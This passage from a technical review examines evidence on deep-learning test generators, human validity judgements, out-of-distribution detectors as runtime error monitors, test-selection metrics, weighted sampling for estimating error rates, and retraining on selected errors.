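Testing this requires keeping the search the same and changing only the role of coverage. The experiment with λ comes close to that, and its search found the most errors when coverage had no weight. Yan, Tao and colleagues also report that effective adversarial examples may not increase coverage, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They found that coverage-guided methods usually make larger and more visible changes to inputs than attacks that simply follow the gradient. They compare the resulting inputs to program inputs that violate the program's preconditions.

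The results for Neural Coverage are harder to explain this way. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a search guided by that criterion caused nearly twice as many errors as random alteration. Random alteration isn't designed to cause errors, so the guidance seems to have contributed to the increase. Li and colleagues' argument is strong for neuron coverage and its early refinements, but it doesn't show that no criterion can help. Still, nearly half of the randomly altered images caused errors, so a large error count is weak evidence for a criterion unless the paper also reports the count for random alteration.

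### What people make of the images

The studies described so far used software to decide which inputs are valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge validity. They define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic.

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, and collected only images that the network misclassified. Each generator supplied 100 digits and 100 house numbers, and four of the five also supplied 20 ImageNet pictures. Every digit was supposed to be a 5 and every ImageNet picture a pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 recruited online either labeled each image or rejected it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella excluded images when the two disagreed about validity, including just over a quarter of the house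 numbers. These were probably the hardest cases, so the agreement figures below may be too high.

They compared the human verdicts with those of two automatic validators. One was Dola and colleagues' autoencoder method. The other, SelfOracle, also uses an autoencoder but sets its threshold from the training data alone. Average agreement was 78%, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so the last column of this table shows how often a validator would have agreed with them by accepting everything:

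| Agreement with people (%) | Dola and colleagues' method | SelfOracle | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67 | 83 | 96 |
| House numbers | 70 | 76 | 81 |
| ImageNet | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Neither validator did better than using no validator. Dola and colleagues' method rejected 256 images across the three datasets, and people recognised 216 (84%) of them. SelfOracle rejected 136 images, and people recognised 107 (79%) of them.

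Dola and colleagues' method did worst on DeepXplore's digits, where it agreed with people on only 11% of the images. It rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not read. Real MNIST images have a perfectly black background, so an autoencoder trained on them rebuilds even faint background noise badly, while people hardly notice it.

On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite error and accepted every picture, including some that people saw as a meaningless jumble of parts. Riccio and Tonella think that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough small details to reconstruct almost anything.

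These results make the 42% figure for invalid inputs look too high, at least for digits. In this study, the autoencoder method rejected 63% of DLFuzz's digits, while people rejected none of the digits they agreed on. The results are less relevant to Berend's filter, which used a different detector and different alterations. But that experiment included no human check, so we don't know how many of the 13,663 CIFAR-10 errors the filter removed were pictures a person could have labelled.

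### Valid images with the wrong label

A tool can wrongly record an error even when the altered image is valid. If an alteration turns a 5 into a 6 and the network answers 6, the tool records a mistake although the network is right.

Sinvad generates images by changing the short list of numbers inside an autoencoder and decoding it into a new image. People judged 90% of its house-number images valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Both automatic validators accepted all of the house-number images, so filtering out unfamiliar images would not have helped. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a paper on Sinvad, reports that Sinvad's input space matches people's sense of what is realistic. This is compatible with the 9% figure, because an image can look realistic while showing a different digit from the original.

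DeepXplore and DLFuzz are the two generators in the study that seek higher neuron coverage. Combining the human verdicts on validity and labels gives the share of their reported errors that were genuine:

| Genuine errors by human judgement (%) | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 74 | 60 | 85 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 48 | 95 |

This is probably the most direct evidence on whether coverage-guided tools find real mistakes. Between about half and nearly all of the errors were real, but the ImageNet figures are based on only 20 images per tool, and the images from each dataset all came from a single class.

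A genuine error may still have little to do with ordinary use. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel changes made by tools like DLFuzz seldom occur in the world unless a camera malfunctions, and they consider such tools better suited to testing security than everyday function. DLFuzz adds faint, calculated noise to images of digits. The digits remain readable, so the network's errors on them are relevant to adversarial robustness, but they are little help in estimating how often it will misread an ordinary envelope.

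Newer generators can make larger changes while keeping images recognisable. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025) compared three types of image generator on five tasks, with 364 human evaluations. Simple autoencoders were good enough for digits. On complex datasets such as ImageNet, diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced more images that were valid but misclassified.

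People can also check only part of a test suite. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) proposes active learning, in which software selects images for a person to judge and learns from the answers. This reduces manual work but loses some accuracy. It seems more promising than relying on an autoencoder alone, because the autoencoders often rejected readable digits.

### Can an unrecognisable input still matter?

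One reply is that deployed systems do receive strange images. Cameras fail, lenses get dirty, and direct sunlight can wash out a whole frame. If a car may receive a completely white image, a tester might reasonably include one in the tests.

Nobody can choose a steering angle from a white image, so a network that gives a different angle for the white image than for the original seed image does not necessarily steer badly. The designers presumably want the car to notice that the camera has failed and slow down or hand over control. That is reasonable to test, but a search that compares steering angles does not test it.

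Dola and colleagues suggest a design that would separate these questions. An OOD detector passes an input to the network only if it resembles the training data, and otherwise the system returns an error signal. Testers would measure the network's coverage using only inputs the detector accepts, and would test the detector on a much wider range, including camera failures. If a white frame got through, it would count as the detector's mistake, whatever angle the network predicted.

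The detector would also have to accept unusual scenes that the car can handle. If it behaved like the autoencoders in Riccio and Tonella's study, it would mostly reject images that a person could read, and the car might keep stopping unnecessarily.

Partial failures are different because the original label often still applies. Mud on a lens may hide a corner of the road but leave it obvious where to steer. An error on such an image is relevant even if a detector flags it. DeepXplore's dark patches look somewhat like mud, but the tool optimizes its changes to cause disagreements and activate neurons, so the number of errors it finds doesn't show how often a dirty lens would cause one. Estimating that rate requires images from lenses that were really dirty, or alterations modelled closely on them.

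## Do unfamiliar inputs and deployment errors coincide?

They overlap, but the overlap depends on the kind of shift and on how common it is. An input can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and the model's prediction can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs in use:

| | Predicted correctly | Predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in-distribution inputs | 855 | 45 |
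| 100 out-of-distribution inputs | 60 | 40 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects the whole bottom row. It catches 40 of the 85 errors and discards 60 correct predictions. Rejecting 100 inputs at random would catch only eight or nine errors, so unfamiliarity is a useful warning here. But more than half of the errors are on ordinary inputs, which a perfect OOD detector never flags. (A real detector also raises false alarms, because of where the tester sets its threshold.)

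### Testing a perfect OOD detector

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two separate problems. Many later papers on safety used the second as a substitute for the first. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is a mistake. They study runtime monitors, which accept or reject each prediction while a system is in use. If f(x) is the model's prediction and Ω(x) the correct answer, they define the model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

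scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor rejects every input outside the scope, which amounts to detecting the model's errors. The scope depends on the model and changes when developers retrain it, whereas the set of in-distribution inputs depends only on the task and the training data.

The boundary of that set is also vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by increasing factors. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It isn't clear at which factor an image becomes out-of-distribution. If half of the inputs were original images and half were brightened by a factor of 3, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of the predictions it rejected would be correct.

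Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. They tested two networks on three ordinary datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), each paired with nine OOD sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three contained adversarial images. The median share of errors caught was below 93% for new classes and lower for altered and adversarial images. The detector also rejected many correct predictions on the altered and adversarial images.

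Even 93% is probably too favorable, because it depends on the share of new-class images. The network gets every new-class image wrong, and the perfect detector catches them all. If the network has 95% accuracy on ordinary images, the detector catches 95% of all errors when half of the inputs come from new classes, but only 17% when one in a hundred does.

The team also compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations of network and OOD set. The monitors ranked differently at detecting OOD inputs than at detecting errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the smallest box that contains the training activations and rejects inputs outside it, much as boundary coverage does. It caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at detecting OOD inputs.

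That monitor improved slightly when Guérin and colleagues built it without the training images that the network misclassified. ResNet-34 got only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong, but such images tend to be outliers, and a few outliers can make a box much larger. Across all combinations, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were correct. The limits for boundary coverage also come from the most extreme training activations, so the same change might be worth trying there.

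### New classes and changed appearance

Detecting a photograph of an unknown object is a different task from detecting a sketch of a familiar one, but most out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets mix the two. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a set of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes but from the same larger collection. The photographs look much like ordinary ImageNet ones, so a detector has to recognise the new class without relying on a change in style.

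The table shows four of the nine detectors they tested on 13 networks. Each figure is the percent chance that an image the detector should flag gets a higher OOD score than one it should accept. Guessing would give 50. Max-logit uses the last layer's largest output before softmax, and ViM combines those outputs with the activations of an earlier layer.

| | New classes against ordinary photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes | Errors against correct predictions, photographs and new classes | Errors against correct predictions, sketches and new classes |
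|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 | 76.8 |
| Max-logit | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 | 72.6 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 30.7 | 65.9 | 51.0 |

The second column is below 50 for every detector, so a sketch of a known object usually got a higher OOD score than a photograph of an unknown one. A monitor using these scores would reject many sketches before it rejected the new classes.

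This sensitivity to appearance can have little to do with whether the model classifies an image correctly. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had labelled correctly, and the network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. But the detector ViM rated the original photograph as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class images, and the zoomed version as more ordinary than only 61.6% of them. The detectors even reacted to blur and noise on untrained networks with random weights, which have no training distribution to compare an image with.

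The oldest and simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, was the best at finding errors in every comparison. Max-logit beat it slightly at finding new classes, but the reason is awkward. Max-logit did not give the new-class images higher OOD scores. It gave lower ones to ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified. On a test for new classes this counts as an improvement, because those photographs are in-distribution, but a monitor that accepts more of them lets more errors through. (The ranking may not hold for newer networks, since Mahalanobis detectors did best on most of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.)

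### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is in the detection methods themselves, not only in the choice of test set. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need to learn the features that distinguish both from an aeroplane. It may therefore label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to tell them apart. Some detectors measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, but neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another source.

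A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was given images of dogs, their activations almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a dog had only a 54% chance of getting a higher Mahalanobis score than an image from the three known classes. Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many in-distribution ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence is appropriate, but confidence-based detectors could distinguish these photographs from images of new classes only about 60% of the time.

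Modelling the training data directly doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. In-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a value x, the ratio of the two densities is:

(density of x among OOD values) / (density of x among in-distribution values) = exp(2x − 2)

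At x = 1.5 the ratio is 2.7, so if the two sources are equally common, the value is probably OOD. At x = −3 the ratio is 0.0003, so the value is almost certainly in-distribution. But −3 is about 29 times rarer than 1.5 in the training data, so a detector that flags rare values would flag −3 first. To avoid this, a tester has to know something about where the OOD inputs will come from.

This criticism differs from that of Guérin and colleagues, who argue that OOD detection is a poor goal for a monitor. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors do not achieve that goal. A detector that is bad at OOD detection can still be good at catching the classifier's errors. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, for example, the classifier may well choose the wrong one, so low confidence is a useful warning whether or not the photograph is OOD. This fits the finding that maximum softmax probability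 is the best of the nine detectors at catching errors.

One of Li and colleagues' examples shows the difference. It uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty-based detectors, with a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary examples, accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count these acceptances as failures, but SNLI has the same task and labels, so the model could get many of its examples right, and a monitor should accept those.

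They also report a drawback of Outlier Exposure, the method Berend used to filter generated images. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier this way reduced its accuracy on images with a changed appearance by more than 10%, because the training had lowered its confidence on a wide range of images. Developers can avoid this by using a separate copy of the network as the detector. If they retrain the deployed classifier itself, it may detect more new classes but classify foggy images less accurately.

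### The case for OOD detection

One argument for OOD detection is that developers can measure the error rate on in-distribution inputs before deployment, but not the rate on OOD inputs, because they lack labelled examples of every condition the system will meet. In the example of 1,000 inputs, the in-distribution error rate is 5%. If the share of OOD inputs rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5%. With a perfect OOD detector, the error rate among accepted predictions stays at 5%, although the system now rejects half of its inputs. Developers have no such assurance with an error detector, because they can measure its performance only on the kinds of errors they already have.

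Rejecting inputs from new classes also does not reduce accuracy, and Yang and colleagues note that finding them is useful for a system meant to keep learning.

Developers can monitor for both unfamiliar inputs and errors. European aviation guidance treats a model's inputs and outputs as separate monitoring targets, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls OOD detection and failure prediction complementary and assesses them jointly. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) uses a combined test in which a monitor should accept only correct predictions on in-distribution inputs. In the example, such a monitor would accept 855 inputs and reject 145, including the 60 OOD inputs that the model got right.

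This defence is convincing for new classes and for conditions the designers never considered, but much weaker for changes they expect the system to handle, such as fog or darkness for a car. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also concerns aircraft landing, repeats Guérin and colleagues' conclusion that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

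An OOD detector helps a tester less than it helps a monitor, which has to act without access to the correct answer. A tester can label the inputs and count the errors directly, and then needs the detector only to judge which errors are relevant to the task.

### How many errors come from shifted inputs?

In the largest recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 metrics for selecting test inputs. Each metric selects 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from a large unlabelled set for people to label. Unlike a coverage-guided search, it doesn't alter the inputs. The inputs were handwritten digits, road images for predicting steering angles, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and Android apps to classify as malware or harmless.

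The study covers five kinds of shift: corrupted inputs, adversarial inputs, natural shift (data for the same task from another dataset), temporal shift (apps from later years) and label shift. Combining these with 13 models gave 30 settings. Ten metrics applied to all 30 settings, and five applied only to the 22 that involved classification. With four budgets, that gives (10 × 30 + 5 × 22) × 4 = 1,640 scenarios.

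Like the earlier calculation for LeNet-5, this table assumes that accuracy on the ordinary half of each mixed test set stayed the same:

| Shifted inputs | Errors among ordinary inputs (%) | Errors among shifted inputs (%) | Share of all errors that are on shifted inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial | 1.3 | 98.6 | 99 |
| Digits, corrupted | 1.3 | 14.5 | 92 |
| Digits from another dataset | 1.3 | 13.2 | 91 |
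| Apps from 2018 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 90 |
| Film reviews, corrupted | 12.4 | 37.6 | 75 |
| Customer reviews | 12.4 | 29.8 | 71 |

The last column is the share of errors that a perfect OOD detector would catch. It is high in every row, but the model still gets most shifted inputs right in every row except adversarial digits. For the 2018 apps, 93% of the predictions that the detector would reject are correct. The steering model scored 98.4% both on the original images and on a set in which half the road images came from another dataset, so that shift did no measurable harm.

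### Which metrics find the errors?

The next table shows averages over the four budgets, whose mean size is 125 selected inputs. DeepGini selects the inputs for which the classifier spreads its probabilities most evenly over the classes. The "gap" is the difference between a model's accuracy on the selected inputs and its accuracy on the full test set, in percentage points.

| | Errors found, classification | Gap, classification | Errors found, steering | Gap, steering |
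|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 73.1 | not applicable | not applicable |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Random selection | 16 | 2.0 | 38 | 1.6 |
| k-multisection coverage | 14 | 6.7 | 52 | 13.4 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 13.8 | 66 | 20.0 |

Distance-based surprise found the most errors in 21 of the 22 classification settings. The measure depends on how close the other classes are, as well as on how unfamiliar the input is. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the first factor, which makes it pick out inputs near the boundary between two classes. The result therefore may not show that unfamiliar inputs and errors coincide.

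Likelihood-based surprise measures only how rare an activation trace is, and it did much worse than distance-based surprise. On the original test sets for three digit classifiers, it found 6.25, 6.25 and 0 errors, about as many as random selection (6.75, 4.5 and 1), while distance-based surprise found 45, 79 and 60. Rarity alone apparently did little to predict which ordinary digits the networks would misread. The same measure did better in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021), which used it to guide the selection of 200 digits for LeNet-5 and found 24 errors, against about 3 for random selection. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

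Selecting inputs by neuron coverage found the most errors in the steering task but fewer than random selection in classification. The difference was largest on test sets in which half of the inputs were adversarial, where it found 122 errors among 125 road images but fewer than two among the digits it selected. LeNet-5 misread almost every adversarial digit, so nearly all the selected digits must have been unaltered. Maximising neuron coverage therefore favoured adversarial inputs for the steering network but avoided them for LeNet-5. The steering counts are averages over 11 error tolerances from 0° to 25°, and they are inflated for every metric because nearly every prediction counts as an error at 0°.

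A large number of errors can also come from very few faults. For one film-review classifier, distance-based surprise found 123 errors, but they formed only two clusters of similar errors. Random selection found 21 errors in four clusters. The DAT metric, which combines uncertain in-distribution inputs with randomly chosen OOD ones, found the most clusters, with 35 errors in 7.5 clusters on average. If each cluster is a separate fault, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a developer would learn more from DAT's 35 errors than from the 123 found by distance-based surprise.

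### Why an error-finding suite cannot estimate the error rate

Distance-based surprise found 105 errors, which make up 84% of the inputs it selected. That is far above the models' average error rate, which random selection puts at about 12%, mostly because the metric selects inputs that are likely to be errors. Selection can also make the error rate look too low. On the half-adversarial digits, LeNet-5 was right about 50% of the time, but the suite selected by neuron coverage made it look almost perfect.

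Random selection avoids this problem because every input is equally likely to be chosen. Its average gap of 2 points is about what sampling theory predicts for 125 inputs. But most of the labelling effort goes to inputs that the model gets right. For a network with 99% accuracy, 200 random tests will reveal about two errors.

Weighted sampling is a compromise. The tester makes suspicious inputs more likely to be selected and then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. Let N be the number of inputs available, n the number of draws and π(i) the chance that a single draw selects input i. Let z(i) be 1 if the model is wrong on that input and 0 if it is right. The simplest version, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, is:

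estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ z(i) / (N × π(i)), summed over the n draws

With random selection, π(i) is 1/N and the formula gives the plain share of errors.

If each OOD input among the same 1,000 is nine times as likely to be drawn as each in-distribution input, each draw selects a given OOD input with probability 1/200 and a given in-distribution input with probability 1/1,800. On average, half of the draws are OOD, so a typical set of 40 draws contains 20 OOD inputs with 8 errors and 20 in-distribution inputs with 1 error.

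The unweighted error rate is 9/40, or 22.5%. The weighted estimate counts each OOD error as 200/1,000 = 0.2 and each in-distribution error as 1,800/1,000 = 1.8. This gives (8 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/40 = 8.5%, which is the true rate. A random sample of 40 would contain only three or four errors. Its estimate would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the weighted estimate, so the tester finds more errors with almost no loss of precision.

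The estimate is sensitive to errors on inputs that did not look suspicious. It would be 4% if the 20 in-distribution inputs happened to contain no errors, and 13% if they contained two. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) found that some of their sampling schemes produced wild estimates whenever the sample included an error that the model had made with high confidence. A simpler scheme, which used the formula above and drew inputs in proportion to the model's lack of confidence, was more stable. On digits, it found an average of 70 errors in 200 tests, compared with 15 for random selection, and estimated accuracy about as well as random selection did.

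Their 2021 method, DeepEST, is more aggressive because it adjusts the selection chances as it goes, favouring inputs that look suspicious once it has drawn others like them. In tests on five networks, the version that used confidence found between 2 and 24 times as many errors as random selection, but its accuracy estimates were less precise on all five. A version that combined confidence with distance-based surprise found between 2 and 9 times as many errors, with estimates that were more precise than random selection on three networks and less precise on two.

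Zhang and colleagues found DeepEST far worse than this, with an average gap of 22.7 points in classification, but they seem to have left out the weights. For LeNet-5 on ordinary digits, about 35 of the 125 inputs DeepEST selected were errors, or 28%, while the true error rate was 1.3%. The difference of 26.5 points almost exactly matches their reported gap of 26.35. Their result therefore comes from treating a weighted sample as a random one and doesn't count against the method itself.

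Weighting cannot correct the error rate estimated from a suite that contains only the most surprising inputs, or only those that raise coverage the most. The other inputs had no chance of selection, so the suite contains no information about their error rate. A tester who wants both to find errors and to estimate the overall error rate has to give every input some chance of selection, or label a separate random sample.

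### Do the rankings hold for other shifts and models?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metrics' rankings changed little between kinds of shift, so a tester need not choose a new metric for each one. This holds well at the top of the ranking, where distance-based surprise led on every kind of shift in classification and random selection usually gave one of the best accuracy estimates. It holds less well further down. On test sets that were half adversarial, neuron coverage came last for digits but second for Android apps, where it found 66 errors and random selection found 11.

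The models were small by current standards, ranging from about 7,000 to 19 million parameters. None was a large language model or a modern image model.

The mix of inputs matters more to whether shift and error coincide. Half of the inputs in each mixed set were shifted, whereas a real shift may begin with a few unusual inputs a day. If apps from 2018 made up 5% of the inputs instead of half, and the error rates stayed the same, a perfect OOD detector would catch 31% of the errors instead of 90%.

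## Does retraining on relevant errors help more than retraining on unrelated ones?

Retraining mostly fixes errors that resemble the ones added to the training data, so whether relevant errors help more depends on which inputs the network will receive afterwards. Retraining on relevant errors helped more in two early experiments. In later experiments, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs raised accuracy a lot, as long as they were correctly labeled and the test set contained more inputs of the same kind.

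### Two results in favour of relevant errors

Berend and colleagues ran the larger of the early experiments in 2020, with 42 networks, 451 experimental configurations and 1.2 million test inputs. They report that accounting for the data distribution in both testing and retraining beat retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%. That figure is the largest improvement, and the best of many noisy comparisons would probably look good even if the method made no difference on average. The comparison also changes the testing and the retraining together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the errors themselves.

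Berend's 2021 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of relevance, although it is a small study, listed in the ICSE (2021) programme as a poster in a student research competition. Berend retrained each network on its original training set plus 10,000 errors from coverage-guided testing. One version used errors picked at random, another used only errors below the OOD threshold, and a third used only errors above it. Berend then tested all three on 2,000 other errors.

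The model retrained on in-distribution errors was 10.05% more accurate than the one retrained on random errors. Retraining only on out-of-distribution errors decreased accuracy by 54.62% on average.

It isn't obvious what the accuracy decreased from. The original network misclassified all 2,000 test inputs, so its accuracy on them was 0% and could not fall. The comparison must be with another retrained network, most likely the one retrained on random errors. Berend also doesn't say whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. If the network retrained on random errors scored 80%, for example, then percentage points would put the network retrained on ID errors at 90% and the one retrained on OOD errors at 25%. Relative changes would put them at 88% and 36%.

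In this example, retraining on OOD errors fixes at least a quarter of the test errors, though fewer than the alternatives fix. The results don't show whether it also does harm, because harm would show up on ordinary test images, and Berend gives no results for those.

### How the test errors can decide the winner

Berend does not report how many of the 2,000 test errors were in-distribution, and this could determine the result. Suppose that retraining on either kind of error fixes 80% of new errors of the same kind and 25% of the other kind. If s is the share of test errors that are ID, then:

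accuracy after retraining on ID errors = 80s + 25(1 − s) = 25 + 55s

accuracy after retraining on OOD errors = 25s + 80(1 − s) = 80 − 55s

If 90% of the test errors are ID, the scores are 74.5% and 30.5%, a gap of the same order as Berend's. If only 10% are ID, the two scores are reversed. Neither kind of error is better for retraining in general here, because the formulas are symmetric between the two kinds.

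The errors from Berend's filtering experiment give a rough idea of the actual mix of ID and OOD errors. About 88% of the digit errors and half of the photograph errors fell below the OOD threshold and so counted as ID. If the 2,000 test errors had the same mix, retraining on ID errors had a large built-in advantage on digits.

They had none on photographs, where the example predicts a tie. The OOD result may well come from the photographs, because the same counts imply fewer than 2,000 OOD errors on digits and retraining needed 10,000, although Berend may have run a longer search. If the result does come from the photographs, the mix of test errors can't explain the gap. Wrong labels might, since the seed's label is least likely to fit the most distorted images. A network that trains on thousands of them learns to attach labels to images that don't show anything.

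### Retraining on one fault at a time

The 80% and 25% in that example are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured in 2026 when they retrained on one cluster of similar errors at a time. Their results on three other datasets were similar to those on handwritten digits. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over three clusters, with the range in brackets.

| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Held-out errors from the same cluster | Errors from other clusters |
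|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67 (61–72) | 21 (20–22) |
| Steering | 87 (75–99) | 19 (18–20) |
| Android apps | 81 (71–86) | 32 (26–42) |
| Film reviews | 79 (56–98) | 16 (12–23) |

Retraining clearly helps most with the fault behind the chosen cluster. But retraining on unrelated errors fixed between a sixth and a third of the remaining errors, which is too many to ignore.

Part of the improvement from retraining on unrelated errors may have little to do with those errors. If a network gives the right label a probability of 48% and the wrong one 52%, almost any change to its weights could reverse the decision. To measure this effect, one could retrain the network for the same time on ordinary inputs and count how many old errors disappear. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the unrelated errors.

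The experiment also counts only the errors that retraining fixes, but retraining can make a network misclassify inputs it used to get right. LeNet-5 misclassified 132 of the 10,000 standard test digits. Fixing 21% of those errors would gain about 28 digits, but misclassifying 0.3% of the other 9,868 would cancel that gain.

"Unrelated" also has a different meaning here than in Berend's experiment. Zhang and colleagues formed their clusters from errors on the original test sets, so errors in the other clusters had a different cause but were still in-distribution. The results are good evidence that the benefit of retraining is specific to a fault, but they don't show the effect of retraining on OOD errors.

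### Keeping the old training data

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, tested OOD inputs much more thoroughly. They started with ten networks, two for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and newsgroup messages. For each dataset they prepared new data containing from 0% to 100% OOD inputs, in steps of ten points. They selected between 1% and 10% of the new data, labelled it, and trained the network for a few more rounds. In total they retrained 71,280 models.

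The OOD images were altered copies of ordinary ones. Six of the eight alterations were simple changes such as rotation, shrinking and brightening, and the other two were adversarial attacks. For film reviews, the OOD data included customer reviews. For newsgroups, the OOD data were messages on ten topics that the network had not been trained on.

Developers commonly retrain a network either on the new data alone or on the new data mixed with the old training set. The table shows the average change in accuracy when Hu and colleagues labelled 10% of the new data. The "new test set" contains the same mix of ID and OOD inputs as the new data.

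| Share of new data that is OOD | Original test set, new data alone | Original test set, old and new | New test set, new data alone | New test set, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 20% | −3.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| 50% | −8.1 | +0.4 | +7.9 | +10.9 |
| 80% | −14.8 | +0.2 | +19.6 | +19.1 |
| 100% | −27.4 | 0.0 | +29.7 | +25.9 |

When Hu and colleagues retrained networks on new data alone, the networks learned the new inputs but began to misclassify many of the old ones. In the worst case, a newsgroup classifier's accuracy on the original topics fell from 87% to 19%. When the old data was included in retraining, the same classifier lost no accuracy on the original topics, and its accuracy on the new ones rose from 0.4% to 45%.

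The last row looks very different from Berend's result. All the added inputs were OOD, yet accuracy on OOD inputs rose by 26 points and accuracy on the original test set did not change. Keeping the old training data can't explain the difference, because Berend kept it too.

These inputs were also different enough from the training data to count as OOD. Hu and colleagues scored them with Outlier Exposure, the kind of detector Berend used, and measured how far the scores differed from those of the training data, where 0 means no difference. Ordinary test digits differed by 0.05 and altered digits by 0.52 to 0.77. The top of that range matches the result for pictures of clothing, which also differed by 0.77. Presumably a person could still read most of the altered digits, and their labels were mostly right, because the alterations were fixed in advance and the team limited the strength of each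 one.

The remaining difference is in how the networks were tested. Hu and colleagues tested each network on the kind of input they had added to its training data, which favours OOD data just as a test made up of ID errors would favour ID errors. Their result doesn't show that retraining on rotated digits helps with anything beyond rotated digits and the other alterations in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also compared retraining on a mix of old and new data with retraining on new data alone, and their results are less clear-cut. On the steering task, mixing raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, 2.1 more than new data alone. But the entire advantage comes from the one setting, out of eight, that used adversarial images, where mixing gained about 28 points and new data alone about 8. Averaged over the other seven settings, new data alone did slightly better, gaining 0.8 points compared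 with 0.3.

On Android apps, retraining on new data alone did better in 25 of 28 comparisons, by about one point on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because each app is represented by 10,000 binary features, about 99% of them zero. In their view, a small pattern can therefore change the network's answer, and the network benefits from concentrating on the new examples. That may be right, but they tested the retrained networks on the rest of the same mixed data and did not separately report accuracy on the original data, where Hu and colleagues found most of the damage.

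### Does it matter which new inputs are labelled?

Developers can rarely label everything, so they have to choose which inputs to label. In Zhang and colleagues' study, finding more errors did not lead to more improvement, although errors seem a natural choice because the network has nothing obvious to learn from an input it already gets right.

In classification, distance-based surprise found by far the most errors, but retraining on the inputs it selected lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average. DeepGini found the second most, and retraining on its selections raised accuracy by 3.59 points. K-multisection coverage found slightly fewer errors than random selection, yet retraining on its selections raised accuracy the most, by 4.37 points on average.

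The gains depended far more on the kind of shift than on the selection method. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| | Random selection | k-multisection coverage | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shift | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Digits, label shift | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Digits from another dataset | 5.97 | 5.57 | 5.04 |
| Digits, adversarial | 38.34 | 37.42 | 37.01 |
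| Film reviews, corrupted | 6.14 | 6.59 | 3.28 |
| Film reviews, adversarial | 7.49 | 8.72 | 5.98 |
| Apps from another collection | 8.81 | 9.75 | 7.42 |
| Apps from 2018 | 0.57 | 0.39 | −23.26 |
| Apps from 2019 | 0.76 | 1.00 | −27.90 |

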